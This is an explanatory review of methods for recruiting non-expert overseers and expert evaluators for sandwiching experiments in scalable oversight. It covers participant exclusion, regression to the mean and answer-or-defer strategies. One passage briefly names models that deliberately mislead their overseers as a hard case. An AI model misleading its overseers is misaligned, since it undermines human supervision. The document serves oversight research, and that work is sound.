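# Recruiting non-expert and expert participants for sandwiching experiments

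## What a sandwiching experiment is and whom it must recruit

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people who cannot do a task themselves can still get reliable work on it from a more capable AI model. It needs two groups. Non-expert overseers work with the model and try to arrive at correct results. Expert evaluators, who can do the task, check at the end how well the overseers did. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability on the task lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Researchers use it to study scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors.

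### Scalable oversight and the missing test

Developers train language models partly by having people rate or compare outputs, then making the preferred kind of output more likely. If the raters can't tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks right to them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that if developers keep relying on human feedback, it must stay accurate even as AI systems reach and pass expert level.

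The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision during training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) applied it to systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", and sandwiching belongs to this later sense. The methods are still largely experimental. Bodkin and colleagues see progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

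It is hard to test directly whether people can supervise a system that outperforms everyone. Bowman and colleagues observed in 2022 that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities. Even with such a system, somebody has to score the result, and if the system beats every available expert, nobody can reliably tell an overseer's successes from their mistakes. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial remedy for this scoring problem. Experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, but a specialist who cannot name the right answer can often still rule out a wrong one, and the paper estimates a system's accuracy from such partial judgments. This helps in grading a model over many questions, but it is less useful for finding which of an overseer's individual decisions were wrong, because ruling out one option often leaves several others open.

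### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to start without waiting for a model that outperforms everyone. Researchers choose a model whose ability falls between that of a less capable group of people and a more capable group, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) finds an earlier form of the idea in a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, but later work generally takes the design and its name from Cotra.

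Bowman and colleagues develop Cotra's example of medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician could read, but also on outdated and debunked research and a great deal of amateur opinion from social media. It may therefore give a wrong answer even when it has the information to give the right one. The experiment tests whether a group of people with no clinical training can get the model to give only appropriate advice, without ever consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay the same and rest on consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. That could fail because a model can be consistently wrong, but in this experiment there are clinicians who can catch the failure.

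The same pattern applies to other fields. People who cannot program could try to match the judgments of software engineers, and people who speak only one language could try to match those of bilingual translators.

The design is attractive because the overseers' position resembles the one everybody would be in with a model that outperforms all experts. They have tools and a capable assistant, but no straightforward way to be certain that a given decision is right. If a method lets non-programmers match engineers, and also works in medicine and translation, there is some reason to expect it to keep working when the model outperforms every expert. This argument rests on resemblance, and Bowman and colleagues warn that present systems differ in many ways from the future ones that worry them most. They count models that deliberately mislead people among the hard cases. The resemblance also depends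 entirely on the overseers really lacking the relevant expertise, so the argument depends on whom the experiment recruits.

### Three roles, two loops and one rule

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a research plan with three roles.

The expert evaluators have the skills or knowledge needed to oversee the model on the task, and they make a good-faith effort to do so. Their judgment is the best supervision available to the experimenters, who use it only as a reference for measuring everyone else.

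The model has most or all of the skills and knowledge the task requires but does not apply them reliably. The paper calls a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as showing it some good examples or training it a little further, would make it perform well. It calls a model misaligned, without implying hostile intent, if the model is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

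The non-expert overseers understand the task and want to do it properly, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Without help, they can neither perform the task reliably nor oversee the model's performance of it. A recruiter has to check that both are true, because someone who cannot write a sorting program may still be able to run one and see whether the list comes out in order, and so would have little difficulty supervising the model. Participants must also be willing to try, because someone who clicks through the questions without reading them will score as badly as a true novice, regardless of what they know.

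The experiment has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the overseers keep trying to get the model to perform the task well until they are convinced that it does. The experts then review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any method of the type under study is sufficient for the task and, if none is, how often the methods fail and how much harm the failures are likely to do. The aim is to make the outer loop unnecessary, because a good method would let people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without experts to correct them afterwards.

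Experts must therefore stay out of the experiment until the final check. The overseers may not use any expert input, including material that experts wrote before the experiment began. In the medical case, consulting a textbook would break the rule just as calling a doctor would. An overseer who once studied pharmacology remembers some of what the textbook says, and no instruction can keep that knowledge out of the experiment. The experimenters can only avoid recruiting that person or measure what the person already knows.

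Studies often relax parts of this plan. In their trial, Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with a model without retraining it, and used existing answer labels in place of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) keeps all three roles and tests whether a non-expert can steer a model towards a professional requirements document for a website. The expert evaluator takes no part in writing the document and judges only how well it matches what the user wanted. With one of the models tested, structured questioning raised the fraction of requirements that the document met to 0.55, from 0.36 with free conversation. In most of the experiments, however, one language model played the non-expert user and another did the grading.

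Kenton and colleagues likewise used weaker models as overseers, because this costs less than hiring people and lets researchers try out variations quickly. Researchers who do this must still decide who counts as a non-expert. A strong model told to act like a novice still has its knowledge, so the experimenters have to show that it behaves as a novice would. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with real user interactions.

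### The ordering requirement

The three roles imply an ordering of abilities, and for tasks with right and wrong answers one can write it as an ordering of accuracies:

U < M < E

U, the unaided baseline, is the overseers' accuracy without the model. M is the model's accuracy when it works alone, and E is the experts' accuracy. All three must refer to the same task under stated conditions, including how long people had, whether they could search the web and how the experimenters prompted the model.

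Whether the ordering holds can depend on prompting alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions, Bowman and colleagues' model scored 57.2% when they asked it directly, the same as the average for their participants working unaided. It scored 65.6% when they showed it five solved questions and used the best-rated of 20 written-out attempts at reasoning. U is therefore strictly below M only if M is the higher figure. Since the design concerns a model's capability, the higher figure is probably the better guide, but researchers should report how they obtained it.

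If U reaches M, the overseers could have done as well by ignoring the model, and their correct answers may reflect only their own knowledge. If M reaches E, the experts can no longer serve as a reference, because they will often be wrong where they disagree with the model.

The size of the gap matters as well as its direction. Researchers can express an overseer's success as the share of the gap closed. Let A be the accuracy of the overseers when they work with the model:

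share of the gap closed = (A − U) / (E − U)

In an invented example, office workers answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether two medicines are safe to take together. They get 55 right alone and 85 right with the model. The model alone gets 75 right, and pharmacists get 95 right. Using the model therefore closes (85 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 30/40, or 75%, of the gap between the office workers and the pharmacists.

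To judge oversight from that figure, we need to compare it with the result of deference, which means accepting the model's answers without evaluating them. If the office workers had deferred on every question, they would have scored 75 and closed (75 − 55) / 40, or 50%, of the gap without supervising the model at all. Only the ten points they actually scored above the model's 75 are evidence that they could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

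The measure is unstable when the gap between U and E is narrow. With U at 55 and E at 95, one additional correct answer moves the share by 2.5 percentage points. If the overseers had scored 90 unaided and the experts still 95, one additional correct answer would move it by 20 points.

### Debate and open consultancy

The protocol, meaning the rules under which overseers use the model, partly determines how much better they can do than if they simply deferred to it. In debate, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for different answers before an overseer who acts as judge. Researchers hope each side will expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed alone.

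In open consultancy, a single model chooses an answer and argues for it to the overseer. The overseer can question the model, but no opponent points out what it omits. Kenton and colleagues describe the chat protocol of Bowman and colleagues as similar. Open consultancy is also close to ordinary use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

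When Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy with language models as judges, the judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. A judge like this doesn't become more accurate by sometimes rejecting the consultant's answer. Suppose the model is right on 75% of two-option questions and the judge follows it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. The judge is then right on 0.9 × 75% of the questions by following the model and on 0.1 × 25% by rejecting its answer. The total is 70%, compared with 75% for always following the model. In the debate version of the test, judges did a little worse when the debater had chosen correctly but were much better at rejecting its choice when it had chosen wrongly. These results don't transfer directly to recruited people because the judges were models, but they show why an experiment on open consultancy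 should report the model's own accuracy beside the overseers'.

### What the ordering asks of recruitment

The experimenters choose the model, but U and E depend on the people they recruit. Every accuracy also depends on the answer key, the set of answers that the experiment treats as correct. This raises three questions, which the office workers and pharmacists can illustrate.

The overseers must lack the knowledge that the task requires. Suppose several of the office workers had worked behind a pharmacy counter. The group would score higher unaided, and some of its 85 correct answers would come from what those workers already knew rather than from the model. The result would show what people with partial training can do with a model, which is not what the experimenters set out to measure.

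The experts must have the skill being tested, because a low expert score inflates the share of the gap closed. If the pharmacists had spent twenty years in management and scored 85 instead of 95, that share would be 30/30. The result would look like complete success even though the office workers had done nothing differently.

*Is the answer key right?* If five entries in a key of 100 yes-or-no answers were wrong, a pharmacist who answered every question correctly would score 95. An office worker who shared the key writer's misconceptions would gain five points for giving the same wrong answers.

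## A non-expert is defined relative to a task and a model

Whether someone can serve as a non-expert overseer depends on the task, the working conditions and the model they will supervise. The pharmacists in the invented example are experts on whether two medicines are safe together, but most of them would be laypeople in a contract dispute. If an experimenter changes the task, the conditions or the model, a participant who qualified last time may no longer qualify.

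In the ordering U < M < E, the unaided accuracy U therefore belongs to a particular person p, on a task t, under working conditions c. For each recruit the lower half of the ordering reads

U(p, t, c) < M(t)

Experimenters can get U directly from a participant's scores. It is harder to measure whether the participant meets the other requirement, that they cannot reliably judge the model's answers either.

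In the website experiments of Zhou and colleagues, users count as non-experts because they lack the attention or the knowledge of software development to fully specify what they want or check what they get. A professional developer in a hurry could therefore count as a non-expert too. But users are still the experts on what the website should do, because only they know what they want.

One study can also contain several tasks. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* drew its 48 questions equally from contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. When asked about each field separately, 16 of 116 people reported professional experience or training in medicine and 10 in law, and 3 had learned a constructed language. A surgeon would be an expert on a quarter of the questions and probably a novice on the rest.

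### Ten people and two tasks

For their 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company that handled qualification, training and payment, and assigned five to each of two tasks. Surge AI paid at least $20 an hour for active work, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers judged that everyone made a serious effort anyway, and each participant sent them several pages of questions and comments.

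One group answered MMLU questions, which come mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. They had no time limit but could not search the web. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark built on stories of about 5,000 words. An educated adult fluent in English can answer these after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The participants were non-experts because they had only five minutes.

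Each person answered 100 questions with the model, a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, and then a separate 100 without it. Participants could question the model freely and restart the conversation when they suspected it was generating justifications for an earlier mistake. They then chose one of four answers and stated their confidence.

The interface showed participants the correct answer after each question. Real overseers get no such feedback, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the sandwiching design. They included it so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. They doubted that the answers taught anyone much subject matter, because the questions were so varied, and average accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the aided work. Since the unaided questions came last, anything participants learned would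 have raised their unaided scores and made the model look less useful, while fatigue would have lowered those scores. Each participant in the MMLU group had answered 100 questions with the model's help, in conversations averaging about eleven turns, before starting the unaided questions.

### Two participants who did too well

On each task, one participant working alone did far better than the other four, scoring 84% against their average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues left both people out of the results, explaining that keeping them would probably have broken the assumption that participants lack some relevant knowledge or skill that the model can supply. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but their other interactions with the two suggested unusual talents for trivia and speed-reading.

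This is a good reason. Both people scored well above the model, whose best results were 65.6% on MMLU and 66.9% on QuALITY. They also scored above the 78.0% and 86.0% that the other four reached by using the model and then pooling their answers, though on different questions. Asking the trivia player alone would have given better answers than using the model.

But a recruiter would not have recognized either of them as an expert. Speed-reading helps little on exam questions without a time limit, and a memory for trivia helps little in finding a detail in an unfamiliar story. If Surge AI had swapped their tasks, both might well have stayed in the data. Cheating would have been a different ground for exclusion, because a participant who looks up answers is working under different conditions, and their score doesn't measure what they know.

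Bowman and colleagues concede that removing the strongest participants creates a "real but unavoidable selection effect" that makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help does no good. The effect was unavoidable only because they had five people per task and had not tested them beforehand. A separate test and a few reserve participants would have avoided most of it.

### What the exclusions changed

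The table gives the published accuracies, in per cent, and an average for all five participants calculated from those figures. The average is (4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6 on MMLU and (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5 = 56.7 on QuALITY.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four retained participants, unaided, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| The same four, unaided, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| All five participants, unaided, average (calculated) | 62.6 | 56.7 |
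| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, shown five solved questions | 61.9 | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Four retained participants with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| The same four with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The weighted vote combines the four participants' answers by treating each person's stated confidence as a probability and multiplying these probabilities across the group, so someone who is guessing has little influence on the result.

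On MMLU the participants were barely less able than the model. Without the trivia player, the other four averaged 57.2%, the same as the directly prompted model. The average for all five is higher than the model's score in two of its three conditions. The pooled answers of the four scored 66.0%, slightly above the model's best result of 65.6%. The ordering U < M on MMLU therefore depends both on good prompting and on the overseer being one person rather than a group. Since 57.2% is an average, one of the four may also have scored above 65.6%, and that person would not count as a non-expert either.

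The evidence for this ordering is much stronger on QuALITY. All five participants averaged 56.7%, below both of the model's results, and pooling the answers of the four retained participants barely improved their score.

The comparison is almost reversed for the requirement about judging the model's answers. The QuALITY participants were far less accurate than the model, but they could ask it for a quotation and search the story for that passage, which let them check many answers they didn't have time to find themselves. The MMLU participants came close to the model in accuracy but had no text to search and little other means of checking its answers. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Their pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 aided questions, and about 16 of those answers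 (19%) were wrong.

The published estimates for experts (for MMLU, a guess at what a committee of specialists would score) allow a calculation of the share of the gap closed:

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8 = 0.55

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9 = 0.63

Participants closed more of the gap on QuALITY than on MMLU, but they could have closed part of it on either task by deferring to the model. Always accepting the best-prompted model's answer would have closed 0.26 of the gap on MMLU and 0.41 on QuALITY. Participants closed a further 0.30 on MMLU and 0.22 on QuALITY, so their gain beyond deference was larger on MMLU. This gain looks solid, as far as four people per task can show, because every retained participant scored above 71% with the model, which is better than the model's best score on either task.

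The effect of the exclusions on these shares depends on how the two strong participants scored with the model, but the published results cover only the other eight. If each scored the same with the model as without it, the share for all five participants would be 0.53 on MMLU and 0.61 on QuALITY, close to the shares for the published groups. If the model instead lowered their scores to the average of the others, the shares would be 0.47 and 0.55. Because of the exclusions, readers can't see whether the model led a strong participant to abandon correct answers.

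### Regression to the mean

Removing people for a high unaided score also biases the baseline if the same score is then used in it, because any test score is partly luck. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the example of blood pressure, where two readings taken minutes apart rarely agree. People selected for an extreme reading therefore tend to be closer to average on the next one. In a study without a comparison group, this regression to the mean is easy to mistake for an effect of the treatment.

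In a sandwiching experiment, some participants score below the non-expert cut-off because the questions happened not to suit them. Their scores would tend to rise on other questions even without the model's help, so attributing the whole rise to the model overstates its effect.

Psychologists have run into the same problem in experiments meant to show that people can respond to things they are unaware of. The experimenters often keep only the participants who scored at or below chance on a test of awareness, then look at how those participants performed on another measure. In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) simulated 200 participants whose scores on the two measures correlated at 0.28. The whole group averaged 101 on the performance measure, and the supposedly unaware participants averaged 64, far above the baseline of zero. According to Shanks, the method must produce such a result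 for purely statistical reasons, so the result is not evidence of unconscious processing.

The size of the effect follows from a short formula:

z(X) = r × z(Y)

Here z(Y) is how many standard deviations a person's score on the selection test is from the group mean, z(X) is the expected distance on the other measure, and r is the correlation between the two measures. When r is below 1, the expected distance is smaller than the distance on the selection test.

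An invented example shows how this affects a baseline. Candidates average 60% on a set of screening questions, and the group the researchers keep averages 54%, six points lower. If scores on two such sets have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the retained group should average 60 − 0.8 × 6 = 55.2% on fresh questions. A short, noisy quiz might lower the correlation to 0.45, and the group should then average 57.3%. In that case, an experimenter who uses 54% as the baseline will find a gain of 3.3 points even if the model gives no help. If experts score 90%, a useless method would appear to close 3.3 / 36, or about 9%, of the gap between non-experts and experts.

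Bowman and colleagues' trial had this flaw, because they used the unaided questions as both screen and baseline, and the aided questions were a separate sample. It probably had little effect on the result. For a person with a true accuracy of 57%, luck on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The trivia player scored 27 points above the others and the speed-reader 40 points above, so both would have stood out on almost any sample of questions. Even if all five MMLU participants had been equally able, removing the highest scorer would on average have lowered the baseline by only about 1.4 points, compared with a measured gain of 18.2. The flaw matters more in studies that use short quizzes or set the cut-off in the middle of the group, because luck then determines whether many of the participants are excluded.

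### Three rules for exclusion

Removing participants after seeing the results lets researchers respond to talents that nobody thought to test for. Bowman and colleagues, for example, might never have thought to test for speed-reading. But this means the rule for exclusion is set only in retrospect. They removed a participant who scored 84%, and their paper gives no cutoff below which that person could have stayed. Without a cutoff, another laboratory could not apply the same rule to its own participants, and a less careful one could adjust the rule until its results improved.

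The alternative is to fix the entry threshold in advance at the model's best-prompted accuracy. Researchers would test candidates on the same task under the same conditions, admit those who scored below the threshold, and then measure their unaided baseline on questions they had not yet seen. Fixing the threshold early stops researchers from adjusting it to suit the results, but they still need the new questions to remove bias from the baseline. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* lists entry thresholds among the causes of regression to the mean, and a threshold has this effect whether it is chosen in advance or later.

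*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* describes several related remedies for pain trials. Repeated measurements before treatment give a better estimate of each patient's usual state. In a crossover design, every patient receives both the treatment and the control, and regression should affect the two conditions about equally. Bowman and colleagues also had everyone work under both conditions, but their unaided condition was itself the screen, so any luck in the selection affected only that condition.

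A threshold still misclassifies some candidates whose true accuracy is close to it. If the researchers admit anyone who scores 65% or less, a candidate whose true accuracy is 70% has a 39% chance of getting in on a 20-question test and a 22% chance on a 50-question test. As with removing participants after the fact, the researchers also learn nothing about how strong participants behave with the model.

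Researchers can instead keep every participant and analyse the results by unaided accuracy. They might report separately on participants below and above the model's accuracy, or plot each person's gain against their unaided accuracy. Only the group below the model would count as a test of sandwiching. The group above it would show whether the model's help harms people who would have managed alone, which Bowman and colleagues lost the chance to see.

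This analysis can go wrong in the same way as a threshold. *Combined bias suppression* also lists splitting participants into subgroups at a cut-off as a cause of regression to the mean. McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff (2014), in *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption*, followed 967 people in New Zealand who answered a questionnaire about their drinking twice, six months apart. The higher the first score, the lower the change tended to be. A plot of gains from using a model would slope the same way even if the model helped everyone equally, because people whose unaided scores were low by bad luck would tend to score higher the next time anyway. Researchers can easily mistake this slope for proof that weak participants benefit most. They can easily avoid the error by splitting the unaided questions in two, using one half to sort participants by ability and the other as their baseline.

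With five people per task, keeping everyone would have produced a subgroup of one. For a trial that small, the separate screening test is better, provided the researchers have reserve participants. A larger study should keep everyone and still give the screening test, because the researchers can then group participants by score without excluding anyone.

### How a stronger model changes who qualifies

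All these rules compare people with a particular model, so screening results go out of date. When Bowman and colleagues published their trial in November 2022, a trivia player who scored 84% on MMLU was too good for it, because the model scored 65.6%. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported MMLU scores of 70.0% for the earlier GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The trivia player would still have been too good to oversee GPT-3.5 but, going by accuracy alone, would have qualified as a non-expert for GPT-4. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus, and 88.2% when the model reasoned step by step. These scores cover the whole benchmark rather than the 100 questions the trivia player answered, so a gap of two or three points proves little about that one person. The 18-point gap with the 2022 model is large enough to be clear.

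Only the model changed in those four months; the participant's knowledge would have stayed the same. That change makes overseers easier to find, but an experiment with this participant would be nearly worthless. With U at 84, M at 86.4 and E at 90, the gap between U and E is only six points. Deferring to the model on every question closes 40% of that gap, and one more correct answer in 100 changes the share closed by almost 17 percentage points. Someone who scores about as well as the model may also know many of the answers that the model gets wrong. The reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests that such knowledge contributed to the 2022 results, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

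The four retained participants would make better overseers for GPT-4, because their score of 57.2% is far below its 86.4%. But by simply deferring to GPT-4, they would close 89% of the gap to the estimated experts (29.2 of 32.8 points), compared with 26% for the best-prompted model of 2022. Only the remaining 3.6 points could show any skill at supervision. An experimenter who wants to use the stronger model needs a harder task, and must then test the participants again on that task.

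## Participants who already know some of the answers

The four people who averaged 57.2% on MMLU in 2022 were more likely to be right on some questions than on others. People in a group with that average usually know some of the answers and guess the rest. A chemistry teacher might answer the chemistry questions at once and have no idea about international law. A participant with such uneven knowledge can score higher than the model without evaluating any of its answers.

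In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy in which participants answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. They suspect that this strategy explains part of the gain Bowman and colleagues measured.

### The arithmetic of answer-or-defer

Let K be the share of questions whose answers a participant knows, and m the model's accuracy. If the participant guesses evenly among four options on the remaining questions, then

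unaided accuracy = K + (1 − K) / 4

If the participant instead accepts the model's answer on those questions, then

assisted accuracy = K + (1 − K) × m

These formulas assume that people can tell which answers they know and hold no false beliefs about the others. They also assume that the model is equally accurate whether or not the participant knows the answer.

An unaided score of 57.2% gives K = (0.572 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.43. When asked directly, the model also scored 57.2%, so the predicted assisted accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%. The four participants scored 75.4% with assistance.

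This close match depends on which of the model's scores one uses for m, so the calculation is only illustrative. The table repeats it, in per cent, for both tasks and for two ways of prompting the model.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Share of answers known (K, calculated) | 43 | 31 |
| Predicted, using the model asked directly | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Predicted, using the model's best result | 80.4 | 77.3 |
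| Observed with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |

With the directly prompted model, the prediction is almost exact for MMLU and nearly five points too low for QuALITY. With the best-prompted model, it is five points too high for MMLU and almost exact for QuALITY. Sampling error alone is at least two points for an average of four people over 100 questions, so neither the matches nor the misses are strong evidence.

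Independence is also doubtful, because questions that are easy for people tend to be easy for models. With the best-prompted model at 65.6% overall, answer-or-defer would also produce the observed MMLU score if the model correctly answered 77% of the questions the participants knew and 57% of the others. Answer-or-defer could therefore account for the whole MMLU gain, but this arithmetic can't show that participants used it.

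### Errors that the strategy lets through

Subtracting m from the assisted accuracy gives the participant's advantage over pure deference:

assisted accuracy − m = K × (1 − m)

This is the share of questions that the model gets wrong and the participant can answer without its help. On MMLU, it is 0.43 × 0.428, or 18.4 percentage points.

On the other 57% of questions, the participant accepts whatever the model answers. The model is wrong on 42.8% of these, or about 24% of the whole test, and the participant catches none of these errors. Those are the questions a sandwiching experiment is about. The participant does overrule the model on some questions, but only because they already knew the answers.

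The advantage shrinks as the model improves. With GPT-4's published MMLU score of 86.4%, the same K gives only 5.8 points. The advantage also shrinks as questions get harder and K falls. It reaches zero when nobody knows any of the answers, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

### Conversation length in the 2022 transcripts

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' trial. On MMLU, participants took an average of 4.52 turns before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one. Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. Accuracy was highest when participants never consulted the model.

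Bowman and colleagues also ran a replication with a stronger model, where the pattern was steeper. Correct answers came after 3.61 turns on average and wrong ones after 5.80, and each additional turn was associated with 15% lower odds of a correct answer. On QuALITY, there was no relationship in either dataset. In the original trial, correct and wrong answers followed almost the same number of turns (4.53 and 4.54).

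The correlation between longer conversations and wrong answers has two possible explanations. Participants could have answered at once when they knew the answer and turned to the model when they didn't, or they could have supervised carefully, spending longer on hard questions and still getting more of them wrong. The questions answered with no conversation are better evidence for the first explanation, because participants plainly relied on their own knowledge to answer them.

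In notes to Bowman and colleagues, participants described asking the model for definitions before asking for an answer, and testing each option as a separate true-or-false question after resetting the conversation. Someone who simply deferred to the model would have needed only one message. So participants probably mixed answer-or-defer with real questioning. The data can't show how much each contributed, because the unaided and aided conditions used different questions and nobody recorded what a participant thought of an MMLU question before the model answered it.

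QuALITY gives better evidence of supervision, because participants could not already know an unfamiliar story but could check the model's answers against the text.

### A test with questions near chance

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants could question the model freely but could not search the web, and they typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

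The researchers planned to admit only people who reported no professional experience in medicine or law and no experience with Lojban. They abandoned this screen and opened the study to other Prolific users in the United Kingdom because so many candidates dropped out after a preliminary reasoning test. They could still check whether the participants were novices, because everyone gave an answer before consulting the model. These first answers were correct 55% of the time. Guessing between two options would be correct 50% of the time, so K is about 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10%.

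Participants would have scored 77.5% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75) if they had used answer-or-defer perfectly. They scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's first answer. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, in which the model argued once for each option. That group scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%. The group without the debate scored 69%, reliably below the model.

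One reason is that participants couldn't tell which answers they knew. When they rated their first answer as better than a guess, it was right only 60% of the time. Anyone who chose such an answer over one from a model with 75% accuracy lost points on average.

According to the published counts, the model's first answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. To reach 71% overall, they must also have rejected roughly 100 correct answers. They rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But right answers were three times as common, so participants would have had to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones to do better than always accepting the model's first answer.

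Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant was right and the model's first answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. In 40 conversations, participants drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by probing the model in several ways, or did both. Those 40 are the study's best examples of supervision, although some of the participants may have been right by luck because the questions had only two options.

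The one-turn debate did not reliably change overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it raised accuracy on the questions where the model's first answer was wrong. This is a reason to test debate again on a larger set of model errors.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave overseers more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork and registered their analysis in advance. Each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions from the same four fields, at $17.50 a question. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

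Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help people check its answer. Their scores did not differ significantly from the other group's (73% against 74%). In the first wave of 67 people, the research questions seemed to lower scores (72% against 74%), but that difference disappeared in the second wave of 39, who earned an extra $15 for most correct answers. At 20 minutes a question, each participant spent about 16 hours on research and was no more accurate than someone who accepted all of the model's answers.

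In both groups, participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. In their written explanations, many treated a failure to find anything against the answer as support for it, and one wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes.

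Some of that rise could be reasonable. Suppose participants who research the model's answers detect 30% of the wrong ones and never come to doubt a right one. A person who starts out 75% confident and finds no error should raise their confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%, even on questions where the model happens to be wrong. But such research would also have raised accuracy to 82.5%. Since accuracy stayed at 73% to 74%, participants must have abandoned correct answers at least as often as they corrected wrong ones. The accuracy figures are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the rise in confidence.

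The researchers also tested whether participants' backgrounds mattered, and found no significant effect of experience in medicine or law, having learned a constructed language, or native-level English (p ≥ 0.26). This is weak evidence that expertise made no difference, because very few participants had relevant experience and the analysis estimated one effect for each background across all 48 questions. The 36 questions on other subjects would have diluted a surgeon's advantage on the 12 surgery questions.

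### Choosing questions near chance

To keep answer-or-defer from explaining a result, a recruiter can choose questions on which overseers score close to chance. By the formula, if the model is right 75% of the time and the researchers want the strategy to add no more than two percentage points, overseers can know the answers to at most 0.02 / 0.25, or 8%, of the questions (K). They may then score up to 54% unaided on questions with two options and up to 31% on questions with four.

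Establishing this takes many pilot answers. The 768 first answers in the Prolific study gave a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 58%. Narrowing it to plus or minus two percentage points would take about 2,500 answers, such as 48 from each of 52 people. The pilot participants should come from the same pool as the overseers but not take part in the experiment.

Researchers need to run the pilot under the same conditions that overseers will have, but without the model. In the Upwork study, participants started near chance. The published averages imply that they typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 54% before seeing the model's answer. But ten more people answered the same questions using only web search, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group was small and not randomly assigned,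 so 73% is a rough figure. Still, it suggests that U was almost equal to M for someone with a browser and 20 minutes.

A group can also score near chance on average when its members hold strong beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 Prolific participants on scientific topics unfamiliar to most people, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of each group began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In one group, 51% of the first answers to the specific questions were correct. The formula would put K at about 2%, although many of these people had a definite view.

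Four-option questions can hide partial knowledge in another way. Someone who can always rule out two wrong options scores 50% by guessing between the other two, even if K is zero. They would also catch the model whenever it picked an option they had ruled out. With only two options, ruling one out is the same as knowing the answer, so K is easier to interpret.

### First answers and pure deference

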